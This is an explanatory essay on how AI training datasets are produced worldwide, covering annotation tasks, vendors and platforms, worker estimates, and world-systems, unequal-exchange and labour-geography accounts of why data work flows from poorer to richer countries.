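# The international division of labour in making AI datasets

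## How AI datasets are made, by whom and where

Most AI systems learn from examples. A program that tells dogs from other animals has learned from thousands of photographs that people marked "dog" or "other", and a chatbot has learned in part from answers that people wrote or ranked. Producing, labelling, checking and correcting this material is called data work, and the part that attaches labels, ratings or corrections to data is called annotation. Data workers seldom work for the company that will use the dataset. That company, the lead firm, orders the dataset, sets its specification and owns it. It usually buys the labour from a vendor, which may employ its own staff, hire subcontractors or run a website where people sign up for tasks.

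Lead firms cluster in North America and Europe, with growing numbers in China and India. Many of the people who label data for them live in countries such as the Philippines, Kenya, Madagascar and Venezuela, and earn far less than the engineers who use their labels. Scholars disagree about why. World-systems theorists argue that a rich core profits from a poorer periphery. Labour geographers study how local institutions and workers' own choices shape the market, while trade and development economists ask where each kind of work costs least and what the jobs do for poor countries. Throughout the dispute, scholars also ask who decides that outlining pedestrians is unskilled work and that grading a legal answer is expert work.

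### The kinds of data work

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) provides the usual classification, which sorts tasks by the point at which they enter the making of an AI system. Its evidence is mostly French and comes from a questionnaire answered by 908 workers on the platform Foule Factory, and from interviews with some of them and a few workers from elsewhere.

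Data preparation comes before training and includes generating data and annotating it. Foule Factory's workers recorded themselves reading French sentences aloud, removed names and birth dates from CVs, and circled the tomatoes in pictures of salads. One worker had no idea what the tomato task was for. The price of annotation depends on how detailed it is. Clients paid a cent or two to have an image categorised, less than ten cents for a bounding box (a rectangle drawn around an object), and a few dollars per image for semantic segmentation, in which every pixel gets a label.

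Verification happens once a system is in use. A transcriber whom the researchers call J. spent six months listening to short recordings of people talking to a voice assistant. She checked the software's transcripts against the recordings, corrected the mistakes and tagged any noise that might explain them.

In impersonation, people do the job that the customer believes software is doing. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes "smart" cameras in French shops that were supposed to alert guards to shoplifters automatically. Workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, watched the pictures and spotted the shoplifters. Impersonation is not always fraudulent. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every request by hand for eight months to learn what their program would have to do. As late as May 2019, humans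 placed up to a quarter of the calls for Duplex, Google's restaurant-booking service.

The categories overlap, since J.'s corrections also became training data. They were first used to describe platforms but have still worked well elsewhere. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) applied them to office-based vendors.

Chatbots brought further tasks. The large language models behind them are first trained on a mass of unlabelled text. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes how people then supply prompts, example answers and rankings of the model's own attempts. Commonly, a second model is trained to predict those rankings, and its predictions guide the first model's training. Ranking fits the 2020 scheme awkwardly, because the worker checks an output to produce training data. A more recent task is writing grading criteria. For a medical question, these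 might list the facts that a good answer must contain and the errors that should lose it marks. Software can apply one person's list to thousands of answers, whereas a single label applies to only one item.

Some labelling jobs require a doctor or a lawyer. Privacy International distinguishes "expert" labellers from the far more numerous generic ones, but adds that both are "technically performing the same type of work" and differ in the knowledge a task may require.

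### One street photograph

Two studies together show the route an image takes. Schmidt (2019), in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, followed carmakers' demand for labelled pictures in 2018. He interviewed six heads of vendor companies and five workers. Their platform had recommended most of the workers as particularly successful. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024), in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, drew on observation and 46 interviews in Kenya and Uganda at Sama, a vendor that specialises in images.

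A driving dataset starts with a test car filming streets, which for many of the pictures in Schmidt's study were in southern Germany. The lead firm, or a vendor acting for it, picks out well-lit stills that are useful for training, because labelling every frame would cost too much. It then specifies which objects to mark, in how much detail and how accurately, and sends the batch out under a non-disclosure agreement. The vendor may well use one name with clients and another with workers. Scale AI sold data to clients, while workers knew its platform as Remotasks, and Kenyan labellers told reporters they had no idea the two were connected.

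The vendor's software often draws provisional outlines before anyone sees the photograph. The platform then splits the job into small tasks or passes part of it to a subcontractor in a country with lower wages. A worker opens the image, corrects the outlines and labels each region as road, cyclist, kerb or sky. Fully segmenting an image without software help can take up to two hours. In mid-2018, Scale AI's list price for a full segmentation was $6.40, or $16 for urgent jobs. Schmidt inferred that this could not cover a Western minimum wage unless software did much of the drawing.

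The labelled photograph passes through several checks on its way back to the client. At Sama, quality analysts, often former annotators with slightly higher pay, looked for missed objects and wrong labels. Every project had to reach at least 95 per cent accuracy, and some clients building self-driving cars wanted 98 or 99. When the instructions did not settle a case, the analysts passed the question to the client, whose answer could change the rules for everyone on the project. The client audited batches and returned the bad ones. Its engineers then trained and tested the model, and used its mistakes to decide which streets to photograph next.

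Other chains are longer. Tubaro and Casilli's team found a French worker who checked a voice assistant for an American lead firm. A Chinese platform held the contract, a Japanese website ran the job advertisement, a Spanish subcontractor handled recruitment and an Italian one managed the daily work. Secrecy makes such chains hard to trace from either end. Schmidt tried to find out which carmakers used which platforms but could not get any of these links confirmed, though reporting for the Pulitzer Center names Volkswagen and BMW among the companies whose spending made the labelling industry grow.

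### Ways of organising the work

Muldoon and colleagues distinguish six kinds of organisation by whether the workers are employees, whether the vendor does anything besides AI data, and whether the work stays inside the lead firm. Three broader forms include most of these, and a fourth has developed alongside them.

On an open platform, registered workers pick up tasks as contractors and are paid by the piece. In the simplest version, the client writes the instructions, judges the results and can refuse to pay. This is cheap and fast, but poor for confidentiality and for training workers. Specialist platforms such as Mighty AI, Hive and Playment trained the workers, provided the tools and checked the results themselves, and guaranteed clients at least 99 per cent accuracy. Their workers had to "level up", as in a game, to reach the better tasks.

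An outsourcing centre is an office in which a vendor's employees work under supervisors. It costs the client more, but the vendor can train a team for one project, record what each worker has mastered, redo a faulty batch and keep sensitive pictures in one building. Sama and CloudFactory are the standard examples. In Madagascar, the same service grew out of firms that already ran call centres for French companies.

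In-house teams work most closely with the engineers and are the most expensive, so lead firms tend to use them for pilots and confidential material. Some arrangements only look in-house. Microsoft's internal platform, UHRS, takes tasks only from Microsoft's staff and authorised partners, but outside vendors supply the workers, who are not Microsoft employees.

Expert marketplaces recruit people for their credentials, typically to write, rank or grade answers in their own field.

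A lead firm's choice of form depends partly on the task. Tubaro and colleagues compared France, Madagascar and Venezuela and found preparation nearly everywhere, above all on platforms, where clients want volume and many different voices or faces. In Madagascar they saw verification only in formal companies. They attribute this to trust, since a client that must reveal proprietary technology, or hide that humans run its product, wants a lasting relationship with a supplier. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is uneven because the team surveyed platform users online in Latin America and visited offices in Madagascar. They themselves rule out strict comparison between countries.

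Where researchers recruit can affect which form of data work looks normal. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers in poorer countries find tasks on global platforms as independent providers, and it studies Egyptians who work that way. Tubaro's team instead interviewed company managers in Cairo and describes small firms with clients in China and the Gulf. Other arrangements don't fit the usual categories. In Madagascar, some workers with good platform ratings share their tasks among relatives in the living room. Another arrangement, according to GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), is an Uber pilot scheme that has let drivers in 12 Indian cities label data since September 2025.

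### From Mechanical Turk to the markets of 2026

Amazon built Mechanical Turk to remove duplicates from its own catalogue, then opened it to outside clients in 2005. The name refers to an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside, and Amazon's slogan for the service was "artificial artificial intelligence".

The platform's best-known product is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled images. Its makers gathered candidate pictures for each category and showed them to workers beside a definition and a Wikipedia link. Workers ticked the pictures that contained the object, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). More workers judged each picture until their votes reached a set level of confidence. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, reports that about 49,000 people from 167 countries took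 part. In 2012 a program trained on part of the collection showed what deep learning could do, and demand for labelled data grew rapidly.

Mechanical Turk's workforce was never evenly spread, although a list of 167 countries may suggest that it was. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis found in 2018 that about 75 per cent of its workers were in the United States and 16 per cent in India, a result that Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, cite as typical of the early research. The workers on a single project could be even more concentrated in one country. More than 33,000 Mechanical Turk workers annotated the images in *Visual Genome* (2016), and 93 per cent of them were in the United States. These figures describe only Mechanical Turk, and they stopped being representative of data work as a whole once its competitors grew.

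The carmakers' money arrived around 2017, as hyperinflation was wiping out Venezuelan wages. Hive's crowd grew from 100,000 to 300,000 in the first half of 2018. Schmidt estimated from web traffic that Venezuelans made up about three quarters of the workforce on Spare5, Mighty AI's platform for workers. There was no typical crowd even then, since Playment's was entirely Indian and that of the German platform Crowd Guru was almost entirely German.

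Clients were also moving work into offices. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) describes the rise of annotation firms with thousands of full-time staff, and *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of Indian vendors, gives quality control as the ostensible reason for the shift. Market researchers valued the world market for generating and annotating AI data at more than $500 million in 2018, and the market for data collection and labelling at $2.2 billion in 2022. These estimates come from different firms using different definitions, so they give only a rough indication of growth.

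Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026 without giving a specific reason. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points to AI systems that now do some of the simple tasks the platform once sold. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organiser, blamed neglect and competition, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The same article lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies now recruiting people to train models.

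In 2020, Tubaro and colleagues argued that AI would always need data work because each task that is automated is replaced by a more detailed one. By then, outlining objects pixel by pixel had already replaced telling dogs from cats. The closure of Mechanical Turk fits that view, since its rivals are still hiring, but it also shows that people who did the old tasks are not guaranteed the new ones.

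### Where the work flows

Casilli and colleagues mapped three main flows of data work, using published studies and their fieldwork in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France. The first runs from South and South-East Asia, chiefly India and the Philippines, to Europe and most often on to the United States. The second runs from Madagascar, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal to Europe through Morocco and Tunisia, where many intermediaries handle administration and management for European clients. A branch of this flow links parts of Africa to the Gulf states and China. The third runs from Venezuela, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico to the United States, with a smaller stream to Europe.

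Language and old commercial ties explain some of these routes. French start-ups, for instance, buy from French-speaking Madagascar. Infrastructure also affects how the work is organised in the supplying countries. Home internet is expensive in Madagascar, so people label data in company offices. Venezuelans work individually on international platforms, often with ageing computers and power cuts.

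The map is schematic and does not show how much work moves along each route. The fieldwork behind it covered users of Microworkers and Clickworker in Latin America, ten companies in Madagascar and one Paris platform. Because its main flows cross borders, the map shows little of the work that stays within one country. The United States has a large internal market, French residents do tasks that depend on French language and culture, and Chinese firms send labelling to poorer inland regions of China.

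### How many people do it

Nobody has a good count of the people who make AI datasets. The most widely used figure, 150 to 430 million, comes from the World Bank's 2023 report *Working Without Borders* and covers online gig work of every kind. Casilli (2023) points out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that this includes freelancing as well as small tasks, so a web designer counts alongside someone who labels photographs. Du and Okolo (2025) nonetheless present the figure in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* as the Bank's estimate of the number of "data laborers".

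The two ends of the range come from different methods. The Bank's researchers reached the lower figure, 154 million, by using web scraping and website traffic to estimate the number of registered workers, leaving out China. They based the upper figure, 435 million, on a survey in 17 countries. Only 132.5 million of the 435 million are "main" gig workers, who earn over half their income this way in 10 to 19 hours a week, or over a quarter of it in 20 hours or more. The remaining 70 per cent do less, and some work only an hour or two. The National (2023) reported that the Bank conceded no reliable source exists for the size of this workforce.

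Earlier totals were lower partly because researchers searched less widely. An estimate of 48 million for 2013 started from revenue and worker data from five leading platforms. The Bank's team deliberately looked for regional platforms and for workers who do not use English.

Platform registrations can both overstate and understate the number of data workers. In mid-2018, Figure Eight claimed 5 million registered workers, Clickworker 1.2 million and Mechanical Turk 500,000. But an account can be idle, and one person can hold several. The Venezuelans in Schmidt's study, for example, switched between Spare5 and Hive in search of tasks. Registrations also leave out employees of outsourcing centres and people who label on a relative's account.

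Only partial figures remain. Schmidt put the number of crowdworkers serving the car industry at several hundred thousand or more in 2018, and another study estimated that France had about 260,000 platform data workers. Neither figure is a basis for a world total, because the first covers one industry during a boom and the second covers a rich country where most of the workers surveyed were topping up other income.

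## Core and periphery in world-systems theory

The main cross-border flows of data work run from poorer countries to richer ones. World-systems theorists, whose explanation for such flows is older than AI, hold that rich and poor countries play different roles in a single economy, and that these roles keep some rich and others poor. The American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein gave this view its best-known form. Other writers developed the theory of unequal exchange and the account of factories moving abroad, and they disagree with him and with one another on important points.

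### One economy, two kinds of production

In *Patterns and Prospectives of the Capitalist World-Economy*, Wallerstein (1984) described the world economy as one division of labour, not as separate national economies that happen to trade. This division of labour took shape in the sixteenth century and now covers the globe, but no government rules all of it. That suits business, he explains in *World-Systems Analysis* (2004), because companies can work with friendly states and get round hostile ones.

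Wallerstein's account of inequality starts from competition. If thousands of firms sell the same thing and every buyer knows what it costs to make, buyers can bargain the price down until almost no profit remains. Firms therefore want protection from competition, and they usually need a strong state to get it. Patents are the plainest example, but states can also protect firms through tariffs, subsidies, generous contracts and regulations that only large companies can afford to follow. Wallerstein calls the result a quasi-monopoly, since a few rivals normally remain.

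Wallerstein calls a production process "core-like" if quasi-monopolies control it and "peripheral" if it is truly competitive. When the two kinds of producer trade, the quasi-monopoly is in a stronger position, and value flows to it from the competitive producer. The terms then extend to countries, because quasi-monopolies depend on strong states and so cluster in a few of them, while competitive production is scattered across many. Countries with a fairly even mix of the two kinds of process are semi-peripheral, and he gave South Korea, Brazil and India as examples. The *Oxford Bibliography in International Relations* notes that many writers now say "Global North" for the core and "Global South" for the rest.

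By this definition, drawing boxes around pedestrians is peripheral if many vendors can supply the work and the client can switch between them. It doesn't matter how easy the work is or who does it, so under these conditions it would be peripheral whether it was done in Kenya or Ohio.

A production process can also stop being core-like. Around 1800, textiles were perhaps the leading core-like industry, and England and a few neighbours made most of them. By 2000 nearly every part of the world produced them, at very little profit. Wallerstein thinks a quasi-monopoly lasts about thirty years before competitors break in. Its owners then move their money into something newer, and semi-peripheral countries compete for the old industry. Some of them rise in the hierarchy as a result, but the hierarchy itself survives as long as new quasi-monopolies keep appearing at the top.

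Wallerstein also argues that employers sort workers by different rules. They apply merit rules most strictly to technical, professional and scientific staff, partly because competent staff make production more efficient. They rank most other workers by race, sex or ethnicity, which admits these workers at a lower level instead of shutting them out. People who pass the merit rules come to feel that they deserve their position and forget that others never had access to the training. On this account, an expert who grades legal answers and an annotator who outlines cars may differ in standing partly because they were hired under different rules.

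Wallerstein explains low wages partly by how households work. Their members pool wages with home production, small sales, rent and support from relatives or the state. Where wages make up less than half of a household's lifetime income, an employer can pay a worker less than it costs to live, because the household's other income makes up the difference. This explanation fits some data workers better than others. Only about a third of the Brazilian platform workers whom Casilli and colleagues surveyed relied on data work alone, but it was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelans.

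### Unequal exchange

Arghiri Emmanuel, a Greek economist who taught in Paris, argued that wages explain the transfer of value from poor countries to rich ones. In a remark quoted in Monthly Review, he said that a rich country exchanges one hour of its own labour for 5, 10 or 15 hours of a poor country's labour.

This can happen even when nobody cheats. Suppose wages are $40 an hour in a rich country and $2 in a poor one. The rich country sells the poor one $800 worth of software and buys $800 worth of labelled images from it, so the trade balances. Wages make up half of each price, and materials, equipment and profit make up the other half.

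| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Price of what it sells | $800 | $800 |
| Wages within that price | $400 | $400 |
| Hourly wage | $40 | $2 |
| Hours of labour it sends | 10 | 200 |

The rich country gives 10 hours of labour and receives 200. This ratio of 20 to 1 equals the ratio of the two countries' wages because wages make up the same share of the price of both goods. If wages were only a quarter of the price of the images, the poor country would send 100 hours, or ten for each hour it received.

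In *Unequal Exchange Revisited*, Emmanuel (1975) set out to explain why prices settle at these levels. His argument needs two assumptions. The first is that law, custom and trade union strength fix wages in each country, so that wages help to determine prices rather than the other way round. The second is that capital crosses borders easily but workers do not.

If a vendor paid $2 an hour and charged what a vendor paying $40 would have to charge, its profits would be enormous. Other investors would open rival offices, and the price would fall until labelling images earned about the same return as any other business. The foreign buyer would then benefit from the low wage through a lower price. Emmanuel writes of countries in this position that one "sells cheaply because one is poor". The wage gap would remain because workers cannot move to the $40 jobs as freely as investors can move their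 money.

He checked the logic with a model of two countries. Country A uses 200 hours of labour to make 32 units of its product, and country B uses 300 hours to make 21 units of another. Each country uses both products as materials and equipment. The price of A's product, measured in units of B's, is p, and both countries earn the same rate of profit, r.

Country A: (6p + 1) + 5 + (70p + 35)r = 32p

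Country B: 16p + 7.5 + (20p + 45)r = 21

In each line, materials, wages and profit on the capital invested add up to the value of the output. Hourly wages are initially the same in both countries, giving a price of 0.5 for A's product and a profit rate of 10 per cent. Emmanuel then doubles the wage in A, so that the 5 becomes 10. The price of A's product rises to 0.614 and the profit rate falls to about 6.4 per cent in both countries. A unit of A's product now buys 23 per cent more of B's, although nobody in either country works any faster. By the same mechanism, low wages lead a country to sell its products cheaply.

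MR Online's *The Context* summarises Emmanuel's view that colonialism laid the foundations of the wage gap between centre and periphery between 1500 and 1800, and that by the 1880s wages in the centre were well above the subsistence wages still paid in the periphery. Emmanuel adds that unions grew strong in the rich countries from the late nineteenth century, while colonial governments suppressed them elsewhere. The gap then reinforces itself, because a country that sells cheaply has less money to raise wages.

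He concluded that if cheap imports raise living standards in rich countries, workers there share in the exploitation of workers elsewhere. Many on the left disliked this conclusion. Clark and Foster (2026) call his 1969 book "explosive" because it challenged both Marxist and mainstream economics. The book included a long debate with Charles Bettelheim, the economist who had supervised his thesis and disagreed with him sharply.

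Wallerstein and Emmanuel give different causes for unequal exchange, though their accounts are easy to confuse because Wallerstein defined the core-periphery relation in 1984 as the exchange of products containing unequal amounts of labour. His later book treats monopoly as the main cause. Emmanuel accepted that monopolies distort some prices, but he thought that breaking them up would do little for poor countries. Other writers use "unequal exchange" for still other mechanisms, and *an overview of theories of unequal exchange* (2022) distinguishes five groups of theories. The difference between Wallerstein and Emmanuel matters for AI because it affects who gains from cheap labelling. The gain goes mainly to the lead firm as profit in Wallerstein's version, while in Emmanuel's, competition passes much of it on to buyers of AI products.

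### Factories move abroad

In the older division of labour, poor countries sold raw materials and rich countries made things out of them. By the 1970s this was changing. In *The New International Division of Labour*, Fröbel, Heinrichs and Kreye argued that companies had to reorganise production worldwide and were moving more and more of it to developing countries.

*The Current Development of the World Economy* (Fröbel, 1980) describes the "world market factories" that resulted. Many stood in special export zones, and their goods could compete abroad without tariff protection. Volkswagen's plant in Mexico was a mixed case, since it sold some cars in the protected Mexican market and shipped Beetles to Europe. Fröbel criticised other researchers for neglecting how companies split manufacturing into small operations. A company that does this can send each operation to a different place. Annotation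 platforms similarly cut a driving dataset into thousands of separate tasks.

Opinions differed on what host countries would gain from relocation. Mkandawire, reviewing the book, noted hopes that it would industrialise the periphery. Fröbel expected little benefit, because the new factories made parts of products for foreign buyers and were exposed to swings in trade. MERIP's *a new international division of labor* (1981) objected that the whole school had generalised from Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan. In the major countries of Latin America, over 90 per cent of multinationals' industrial output was intended for those countries' domestic markets.

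A similar objection applies to data work. Venezuelans on international platforms work for export, but Chinese and Indian annotators also label data for companies in their own countries. A theory built on exports to the core explains less about this domestic work, although Wallerstein's distinction between monopolised and competitive processes can still apply inside a country.

### From iPhones to datasets

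Fuchs, in *Digital Labor and Imperialism* (2016), extended the argument to digital technology. His "international division of digital labour" runs from miners through component makers and assembly workers to software engineers and freelancers. His main example is the iPhone. Chinese labour accounted for 1.8 per cent of its price, Apple's profit for 58.5 per cent, and the profits of suppliers such as Foxconn for 14.3 per cent.

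These figures fit Wallerstein's account better than Emmanuel's. Apple's brand and design are protected, while suppliers compete to do the assembly. If competition evened out profits as Emmanuel assumed, Apple would be unlikely to keep so much of the price. Fuchs builds on Lenin, Luxemburg and Bukharin rather than on Wallerstein or Emmanuel. He takes from Bukharin the idea that unequal exchange comes from differences in productivity, an explanation Emmanuel rejected. The iPhone example is also not direct evidence about datasets. A similar analysis of a chatbot would require knowing what share of its revenue goes to annotators, which is hard to find out because the supply chains are secretive.

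Casilli and colleagues suggest a simpler indicator, the ratio of skilled, highly paid technology workers to data workers in a country. Other things being equal, a higher ratio means a better position in the supply chain, and they name France as a country that does well. A country with 100,000 of these technology workers and 50,000 data workers would score 2, while one with 5,000 technology workers and 100,000 data workers would score 0.05.

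They do not calculate the ratio for any country, and doing so would be difficult while nobody has a reliable count of data workers. A deeper problem is that Wallerstein ranks production processes by profit, and a headcount can miss where the profit goes. Indian engineers on good salaries at a foreign company's office in Bangalore would raise India's score, even if the company's owners were all abroad. The ratio also depends on an assumed line between skilled technology workers and everyone else. If employers began to call some annotators "AI specialists" and paid them a little more, the country's score would rise without any change in the work.

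### Coloniality and data colonialism

Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, describe a "colonial supply chain of AI". It starts before anyone labels an image, with the mining of cobalt, lithium and tantalum. About 60 per cent of tantalum comes from Africa. The chain also includes the electricity and water that data centres use, and it ends with discarded electronics. The stable, well-paid jobs in this chain are concentrated in Western technology hubs, while the insecure or dangerous ones go to poorer countries.

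The article interprets other people's research and reports no original fieldwork. It usefully covers mining, which studies of annotation seldom mention, but this breadth makes responsibility harder to assign, because phones and laptops need the same minerals. The article also compares the pay of Kenyans who labelled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI through the vendor Sama, who took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, with the minimum of $1.52 for a Nairobi receptionist. Unless the minimum is also an after-tax figure, the comparison does not establish that Sama paid less than the local minimum for office work.

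Muldoon and Wu take their framework from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano and the Latin American school of thought on "coloniality", meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. The school draws on world-systems theory but gives race and knowledge a larger role. In Quijano's account, colonisers used race to decide who would do which work, reserving paid work and official posts for whites and imposing slavery or serfdom on others. They also treated European knowledge as universal and everyone else as something to study. Muldoon and Wu see a trace of this in ImageNet, where 45 per cent of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1 per cent each from China and India.

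Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, whose work Muldoon and Wu summarise, use the term "data colonialism" for the way companies capture social life as data and profit from it. In this account, people everywhere supply the data, the main winners are technology elites in the United States and China, and the old divisions between North and South "no longer matter in the same way".

The three theories lead to very different questions about a photograph that a woman in Munich posts online and an annotator in Nairobi labels. Couldry and Mejias would look first at the woman, whose life has become a company's raw material. A follower of Quijano would ask who chose the categories and why the annotator had no say in them. Wallerstein would look at the annotator's wage and the lead firm's profit. Quijano's and Wallerstein's theories at least offer explanations of why the labelling takes place in Nairobi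 rather than Munich. Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism cannot explain this by itself, because both cities supply data.

Colonial history explains only some of the flows of data work between countries. Workers in French-speaking Africa often serve clients in their former coloniser, but Latin America depends more on the United States than on Spain or Portugal. Casilli and colleagues conclude that present-day influences matter as much as historical ones, and they warn against treating AI supply chains as simple copies of old empires.

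### The productivity objection

Many economists would dispute the example of exchanging 10 hours of work for 200. If the worker on $40 has better equipment and produces twenty times as much in an hour, both workers receive the same pay for the same output, so the trade is fair even though the hours are unequal.

Emmanuel disputed a related argument from Marxists in Eastern Europe, chiefly Gunther Kohlmey in East Berlin, that poor countries lose from trade because their labour is less productive. He replied that countries mostly trade different goods, and that poor countries are often very productive in the ones they export. A car that takes 500 hours to build in Britain might take 1,500 or 2,000 in Ghana, but a ton of cocoa that takes Ghana 200 or 300 hours might take Britain several thousand. If productivity in the export trade decided who gained, Ghana should gain a great deal from cocoa.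 Instead, he wrote, workers in European chocolate factories earned 20 to 40 times as much as Ghanaian cocoa growers, even after allowing for skill.

The hours for cars and cocoa are only illustrative, but the reply does answer the claim it was aimed at. It is less effective against an economist's broader claim that a grower's pay depends on what other work is available. If most other work in Ghana pays badly, people will grow cocoa for little, however good they are at it.

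Emmanuel used the Depression as evidence against explaining wages by supply and demand. By his figures, unemployment reached 36 per cent in the United States and only 7 per cent in Italy, yet American wages stayed at three to four times the Italian level. High unemployment therefore need not close a wage gap. Productivity could still explain the gap, since American workers may have produced more per hour in both good and bad years. It is still disputed why workers in poor countries have such bad alternatives. Emmanuel blamed colonial rule and the trade that followed it. His opponents can point to poor infrastructure or a shortage of capital, although he would answer that trade helped to cause those too.

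Data work allows a better test than cocoa does because researchers can directly compare the output of a Kenyan and an American who outline the same pedestrians with the same software and to the same accuracy target.

Emmanuel's model applies less well to data labelling because it assumes that each country makes its own product. Britain had no practical substitute for Ghana's cocoa, but a client can often replace a Kenyan vendor with one in the Philippines. If Kenyan wages doubled, the price of labels might hardly move and Kenya might lose the contract. Better terms of trade would require wages to rise in many supplying countries at once, unless the client needed something that only Kenyans could provide, such as knowledge of Swahili.

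### What would count against the theory

Wallerstein's version predicts thin profits for vendors of ordinary annotation, because their clients can replace them, and large profits for companies whose models or customers are hard for competitors to take away. It also predicts that a task will get cheaper and move to poorer places as more vendors learn to do it, while new and better-paid tasks appear in the core. A vendor in Nairobi that earned high profits on routine labelling for many years would be evidence against this. AI development might also stop being core-like by Wallerstein's definition if many companies sold similar models at little profit, wherever they were based.

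Emmanuel's version of unequal exchange predicts that workers with the same output and accuracy will earn different amounts because local wages differ, and that clients will receive the savings as lower prices. It would be weakened if pay gaps disappeared once researchers controlled for output and quality, or if vendors in low-wage countries kept the savings as lasting extra profit.

Upgrading is harder to use as a test of the theory. Wallerstein expects some countries to rise, so one country's success with AI would not refute it. The theory would fail if most of the countries that now supply data work came to own profitable AI companies and no new group of poor suppliers replaced them. That could take decades to establish, so almost no evidence available today could refute this prediction.

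Some critics think the theory leaves out too much to be tested in this way. The sociologist Theda Skocpol and the political scientist Aristide Zolberg argued that governments have motives of their own, which their place in the world economy cannot explain. For example, a government might pay for an annotation centre to win votes in a poor region. Wallerstein answered that people and institutions act freely within limits set by the system and their own histories. Most would accept that such limits exist, but his answer gives no way to tell how much they explain in a particular case.

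The predictions about skill are easier to check. If Wallerstein is right, merit rules should work less well for people whom employers already rank low. Two lawyers, one in Nairobi and one in New York, might apply for the same job grading legal answers, which requires a test. Equal offers for equal scores would suggest that the employer was paying for what they knew. Wallerstein's account would gain support if the lawyer in Nairobi was offered less for the same score or was never invited to take the test, though an economist might attribute a lower offer to lower wages in Nairobi.

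## Place and workers' action in labour geography

World-systems theory offers an explanation for annotators' low pay in both Madagascar and Venezuela. It explains less well why Malagasy annotators mostly work together in company offices, while Venezuelans label data at home for whichever platform has tasks that day. Labour geographers start from these differences. They study how companies distribute work across places, the laws, internet cables and families already in each place, and what workers do to improve their position.

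### What companies put where

The British geographer Doreen Massey developed much of this approach by studying the regions of her own country. In *Space, Place, and Gender*, Massey (1994) asked which functions companies place in each region and who controls whom. She thought it important, but not enough, to say which regions have the well-paid office jobs and which have the manual ones. A company may keep its headquarters in one region and its branch plants in another, separate research from production, or give each plant a single step of the process. These functions define one another. If one region has all the control, the others must have the work it controls, so nobody can explain a region's position by looking only at that region.

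From the mid-1960s, corporate control in Britain concentrated in London and technical work in the south-east, while direct production made up a larger share of the economy elsewhere. According to Massey, a region of branch plants may lose profits to the headquarters, which also gives more business to service firms near it. A plant that performs one step of production may get its parts from a sister plant and ship its output to another, so it buys little from nearby firms. Massey calls such plants "cathedrals in the desert". Their workers bargain either with a local manager who cannot decide strategy or with a distant head office.

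An annotation office in Nairobi resembles one of these plants. The photographs come from abroad, the labels go back there, and the client writes the specification. The client usually doesn't own the office, but Massey did not think control requires ownership. In Britain, a few large retailers dominated many small manufacturers through ordinary buying and selling.

She argued that a division of functions does not by itself determine who will do each job, what it will pay, how much respect it will bring or which town will get it. These have their own causes, although they influence one another. On this view, the fact that annotators carry out someone else's design cannot explain why employers class outlining pedestrians as unskilled.

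### Moving the work, and moving it back

In *Globalization and the "Spatial Fix"* (2001), the Marxist geographer David Harvey offers a reason why companies keep moving work. Investors can have more money than they can use profitably where they are, and one remedy, which he calls a spatial fix, is to expand somewhere else. Companies that lack customers look for new markets. Companies that lack workers can move to places with spare labour or weak unions, as American manufacturers did along the Mexican border, or bring in cheap workers, as Europe did with its guest-worker programmes. Harvey chose the word "fix" partly for its association with drugs, because the relief does not last.

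The word "fix" also means fastening something in place. An airline can in principle send its planes anywhere, but it needs airports, which can't follow the planes if the traffic moves. Investors have to sink money into particular places to move freely between them, and they may lose it when investment goes elsewhere.

Platform annotation weakens this tie because lead firms pay for little of the equipment. Many of the Venezuelans whom Posada interviewed for *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* (2022) used computers from government programmes, including laptops the state had given to schoolchildren and teachers. A client that stops buying from Venezuela therefore leaves almost nothing of its own behind, while one that has spent months training a team in a single office has more to lose by leaving.

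Herod (1997), in *From a Geography of Labor to a Labor Geography*, complained that mainstream economic geographers and their Marxist critics had both largely failed to treat workers as active. A geography of labour treats workers as a cost that companies compare across towns, along with rent and transport, while a labour geography also considers how workers, who need jobs within reach of home, try to influence where those jobs go. Herod's cases include American dockers, whose union used work rules to influence where waterfront work took place. On his university page, he writes that workers make their own geographies, but "not under the conditions of their own choosing".

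Both approaches help explain Venezuela's role in data work. Collapsed wages and a supply of educated people attracted platforms, which is the older kind of explanation. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), a comparison of Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, describes how Venezuelan workers themselves turned data work into a nationwide activity through informal contacts, on a scale that the study found nowhere else in Latin America. An experienced workforce of this size gives platforms a reason to keep sending tasks, so workers helped to make Venezuela a centre of annotation. This did not get them better terms, and everyone they introduced to the work also became a competitor.

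### Buyers who can go anywhere

Online hiring widens the gap between mobile employers and workers who stay put. Graham and Anwar, in *The global gig economy* (2019), call the result a planetary labour market. Their argument is mostly conceptual, but they illustrate it with a study from 2014 to 2018 that included interviews with 65 people in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda, all recruited from the freelancing platform Upwork. The researchers sought varied experiences rather than a representative sample. The interviewees did work such as data entry, writing and online research, so the study is only indirect evidence about annotation.

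A platform can be compared with a nineteenth-century hiring fair, where farmers and labourers met in one place. Each side could find out about the other, check what it had heard and make offers. A platform lets both sides do all this without meeting, but on unequal terms.

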